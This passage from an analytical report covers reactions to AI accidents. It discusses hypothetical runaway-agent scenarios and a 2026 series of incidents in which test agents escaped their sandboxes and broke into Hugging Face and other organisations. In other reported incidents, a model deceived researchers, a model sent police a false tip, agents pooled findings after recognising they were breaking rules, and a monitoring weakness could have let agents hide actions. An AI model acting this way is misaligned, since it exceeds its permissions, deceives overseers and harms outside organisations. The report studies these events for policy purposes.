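The plans have gaps in the areas that matter most for handling a runaway agent. Zhang and colleagues point out that existing rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and want regulators to require tests for catastrophic abilities as well. The September guidelines are advice to companies and make no promises to other countries. A survey the paper cites found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations. Still, official Chinese documents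 name loss of control over AI as a danger, so an American official calling about a runaway agent would not have to explain the idea from scratch.

### The grid failure and the epidemic between rivals

In the grid failure, cooperation would depend largely on who had built the agent and who had lost power. It would be most likely if an American agent had blacked out cities in both America and China. Both governments would need the same information that night, and the American government would be under pressure to explain itself, as the Soviet government was after Chernobyl in 1986. If only America and its allies lost power, many American officials would suspect China, and an offer of help from Beijing might look like an attempt to find out how badly the grid was damaged. If a Chinese agent was responsible, China would have the logs and a strong reason to release them slowly.

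In the best of these versions, the two sides would probably exchange technical warnings within days, such as how to recognise the agent and which computers it was using. This would require little of either side and help both immediately. The senior advisers in RAND's exercise wanted China's help for the same reason once they learned that AI agents had acted alone. A duty to report runaway agents could follow within a year, especially if diplomats had a draft ready. It would work like the first Chernobyl convention and would not require either side to open its laboratories.

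A joint limit on how capable AI models may become would be much less likely. The blackout would not show how capable a model must be to become dangerous, neither side could easily check the other's compliance, and both would want better cyber weapons and defences. A ban on AI agents in the controls of power grids and nuclear weapons is more likely, because each government would give up less and has its own reasons to want one. Even that could fail if the two governments publicly blamed each other in the first week.

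The epidemic would spread to both countries, so neither could expect to escape the harm, but that shared danger did not ensure cooperation during COVID-19. Each government might suspect the other's laboratories before anyone found the group responsible. The Soviet government lied about the Sverdlovsk leak, so each might also suspect a cover-up. The WHO would be the obvious place to compare evidence, but the United States, one of the two members that would matter most, left in January 2026.

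The AI system's role could start a second dispute. If the group had used an American company's service, China would ask for the group's conversations with the system, and the company and the American government would have legal and security reasons to refuse. If the group had downloaded a Chinese model and run it on its own computers, there might be no record of the conversations. American officials would then blame China for releasing the model, and China could reply that the group had misused a general-purpose tool.

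Both governments have a strong interest in keeping small groups from making diseases, since neither could deter people who expect to die or never to be found. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers under a common standard without revealing anything about either country's AI models. It seems possible that the governments could agree on such a standard within a few years. They could take much longer to agree on what the AI system had contributed to the epidemic, so the resulting rules might barely mention AI.

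## What happened after AI agents broke out of their tests in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July and suspected an AI agent acting on its own. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators connected the intrusion to their test, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but nobody was hurt, and OpenAI's customers lost no data.

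### One disclosure after another

Other AI executives wanted to know more, including how the agents had justified their actions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions because the investigation was still going on, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face's CEO, Clément Delangue, asked for details of the hack and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI and Hugging Face still worked together on the investigation.

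OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, five weeks after its first announcement. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, published an independent investigation the same day. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the breach a "warning shot". It also admits that one of the company's teams noticed in late May that agents were getting around their restrictions. In early July, OpenAI's security staff dealt with an outage that the agents had caused, and testing resumed although nobody in charge understood what the outage meant. The break-in at Hugging Face began within days.

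Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives, including the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who told Straight Arrow that the July announcement was publicity first and an admission of fault second (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained instead that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the breach implied.

Other developers soon reported incidents of their own. The table draws mainly on Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* and, for the last two rows, on Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

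| What the AI did | When | When the public learned of it | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July | 16 and 21 July | Hugging Face reported an intrusion, then OpenAI took responsibility |
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations | By late July | 30 July | Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs |
| A Meta model broke into another company | By early August | 5 August | Meta disclosed it |
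| Google's Gemini broke into three companies | May | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google about it |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | Australia's prime minister announced it |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete applications for US visas | May and August | October | Anthropic disclosed it |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | October | Anthropic disclosed it |

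Australia complained most sharply. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, although the portal held only totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said no personal information had leaked. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI knew about the breach for a month before it told the government by emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings instead of waiting for its investigation to finish. The Philadelphia police also complained of a delay of about two months, although most of that passed before Anthropic noticed the false tip.

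Most of these incidents had happened by the end of July. Reports continued until October because companies were searching their old records, so the later reports don't show that agents were misbehaving more often. By late October, OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

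### Pauses, a delayed model and new releases

OpenAI slowed down several times, but never for long. On 7 August it announced that it was slowing work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which it thought might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had slowed work on a model for such a reason before. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The company estimated that one of its new precautions, monitoring its models, took about a fifth as much computing power as running them.

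OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the slowdown began. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the company's most capable widely available model and the first to reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models the same week.

The second training pause lasted about five days. In September another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and on 26 September OpenAI said it was pausing training of its most advanced models. It resumed on 1 October after barring internet access during training. While testing its new defences, OpenAI also found a serious flaw in a widely used data compression tool, and the tool's maintainers then released a fix.

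On 28 September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had disobeyed instructions during internal tests and tried to deceive researchers. It cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had cancelled the release, planned for October, but Ortutay describes it as a delay. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which beat GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

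Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on the group's combined index of capability. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. The record rose five points in a little over two months, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since 2024. The November releases show that customers had not yet seen any slowdown. They don't prove that developers' calls for a slower pace were insincere, because work on these models had probably started well before those calls.

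### Calls for a slower pace

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories, who later numbered 1,386, included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They worried that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. They said competition discouraged any one company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

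In August the two leading companies disagreed in public about whether to pause. Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on, and days later OpenAI disclosed its first pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful to control, but it dropped that promise in February.

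On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that the whole industry should slow down. He thought that even an extra year or two before models became critically capable would greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with an employee's level of access, that developers cooperate more closely on safety, and that companies in democracies agree on common standards, which might later lead to international agreements. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that OpenAI's Sam Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him, though Hassabis wanted to reconsider parts of the plan. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported outside evaluators but also wanted to speed up the spread of AI's benefits.

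Anthropic committed to the first part of the plan without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. That part was more concrete than the rest, since outsiders can check whether the evaluators are there and what they may see. Nobody set a date for slowing development or said how much to slow it. Cooperation with outside testers was also uneven. At about the same time, Anthropic decided not to give Britain's AI Security Institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to test.

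A dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees could work with outsiders. On 9 October the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests first. According to Korbak, OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. The three said they feared that OpenAI's statements to staff about the firings were discouraging open disagreement.

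Outsiders can't tell from these statements who was right. The dismissals didn't stop outside criticism. Two weeks later, METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

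### What governments did

State attorneys general acted first. Fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, asking it to preserve its records of the breach and suggesting that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 20 August and California's issued one on 30 September, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*.

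Six AI companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a "morally binding" commitment, with President Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later.

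In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, a new White House task force said that developers must report incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary advice on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that undermine its operator's limits or human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. The agencies also asked companies to share near misses, keep logs that are hard to alter, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

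By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for some unintended harm, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

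| Measure | Binding or voluntary? | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Signed; first deadline 31 December 2026 |
| Federal reporting process | The task force says "must", but no federal law clearly requires it | Still in design in early November |
| Federal advice on control incidents | Voluntary | Published in October |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Would bind companies | Proposed; not law on 4 December |
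| California's SB 53 | Binding | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 | Binding | Take effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Binding | In force; investigation of OpenAI open |

The state laws might not have applied to any of these incidents. California usually gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, but they define an incident in almost the same way. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise New York for deciding which developers to regulate by how much money and computing power they use to train a model. That approach can miss an agent built on a small, freely available model, however much access its user gives it.

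OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, which it defines as deaths, disrupted infrastructure, violations of basic rights and serious damage to property. The European Commission has said that security breaches count too, but only in non-binding guidance. The Office may therefore have to decide whether OpenAI had to report the breach, and whether it reported enough.

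### What was already under way

It would be easy to credit the July breach with everything that followed. Much of it had started earlier.

The US government was already intervening in the release of AI models. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported on 8 July that OpenAI had postponed its GPT-5.6 models after officials raised concerns about hacking. In June, President Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to the most capable models, and the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, 2026). The order to Anthropic was more forceful than anything in the Accord, and it came before the public heard of the Hugging Face breach.

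The reporting laws also came earlier. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing its rules for general-purpose models. It was a coincidence that the Commission's AI Office gained those powers 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

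The employees' statement doesn't mention the breach. Its organisers had to collect more than a thousand signatures from employees at rival companies, so they probably started before 21 July. The breach may still have persuaded some people to sign.

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in August, the breach and evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the highest hacking level in the company's safety policy. The second reason alone might have been enough. Amodei also gave two reasons for his essay, the Hugging Face breach and the growing use of AI to improve AI. Shortly before, a researcher had publicly resigned from Anthropic, which added to the pressure.

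The breach more plausibly led to the later disclosures, because it gave companies a new reason to search their records. The state subpoenas and the European investigation were directly about the breach. The five-day pause and the October reporting process each followed a newer incident. The Accord, which came ten weeks after the breach, is harder to explain, because by then the administration had spent months on AI security and was also responding to the industry's calls for a slowdown.

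### How the record compares with disaster research

Disaster research suggests that companies would be slow to disclose an accident, but the record is mixed. OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach within a day of making the connection, far sooner than Boeing explained its software. But Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion, so silence would have been risky. OpenAI was slower with Australia, and Google said nothing publicly until a newspaper called. Neither company seems to have feared a public panic. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating, much as health officials often want to be certain before they warn anyone.

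Blame fell mostly on companies. No engineer became the public face of the breach, as the safety driver did after the Uber crash, perhaps because the agents worked for days without anyone obviously in a position to stop them. Irregular, an outside testing contractor, also got some attention. It was running both the Meta and Google tests in which models broke into other companies, and Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" at the contractor. Critics quoted by Ortutay blamed poor security at the developers, while others worried about agents pursuing their own aims. Both views have some support. OpenAI had not applied all its usual safeguards to the test, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training may have accidentally reinforced some of the agents' behaviour.

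Attention lasted longer than it usually does after a single accident, because each disclosure gave reporters a new story. But polls did not clearly show that several months of coverage had changed public opinion the way the Three Mile Island reactor accident did in 1979.

OpenAI's own response comes closer to what Birkland counts as learning, since its investigators identified specific failures and the company changed what had failed. It isolated its tests more strictly, monitored more of them, and clarified who could stop a test. But another model reached the internet in September, so the first changes were not enough.

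The theory that officials turn to existing proposals fits these events fairly well. Researchers had argued for years that developers should report near misses, and federal agencies included this in their advice within three months. Reporting and auditing are also less burdensome than licences and limits on capability, which were proposed in bills but not enacted. The federal measures were still voluntary, because no agency had powers over AI testing like those the nuclear regulator used after Three Mile Island.

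Rival states responded much as they had after earlier accidents. Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's government called the proposal fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Amodei's essay had given Beijing some reason for suspicion by calling a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world and asking democracies to coordinate first. Still, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned around the same time that AI could threaten the Communist Party through cyberattacks, among other things.

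Later that month the two countries nevertheless agreed on their channel for AI incidents. Each would give up far less by doing this than by slowing AI development.

### Why a near miss is a different test

Under the American agencies' definition, the Hugging Face breach was a full control incident, because the AI agents defeated their operator's controls. For predicting how a society responds, however, it was closer to a near miss, because it could have done serious harm but did little. Nobody died or lost electricity, and most of the organisations involved could carry on as usual.

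We therefore can't use the 2026 incidents to test most of the findings on disasters. Nobody needed rescuing, so we can't tell from them whether strangers would help one another. No mayor had to decide whether to send police to guard shops, no town waited years for compensation, and there were no bereaved families to testify before Congress. The lack of a new federal law by December is also weak evidence about what would follow a blackout. Even Three Mile Island drove thousands of families from their homes, while most people who heard about Hugging Face didn't have to change their plans for the day.

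The record does offer a test of whether people learn from a danger they escaped. Near-miss experiments suggest that they learn more when they can see how close the harm came. OpenAI's July announcement focused on the containment of the breach and the need for better defences. Its much more alarming August report described agents that pooled their discoveries and carried on after recognising that they might be breaking the rules. But the report concerned one company's servers and another's test answers, so readers would have to imagine the same agents inside a hospital or a power station.

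The federal response to the near misses of 2026 was weak, but governments may do more after a disaster, because legislators would be under much more pressure to pass something and the victims would be harder to ignore. Developers, however, might disclose less. OpenAI could call the breach a warning shot and publish a detailed report on it because the harm was small and Hugging Face was willing to cooperate. A developer whose agent had killed people would face lawsuits from their families and perhaps criminal charges, so its lawyers would have much better reasons to advise silence.
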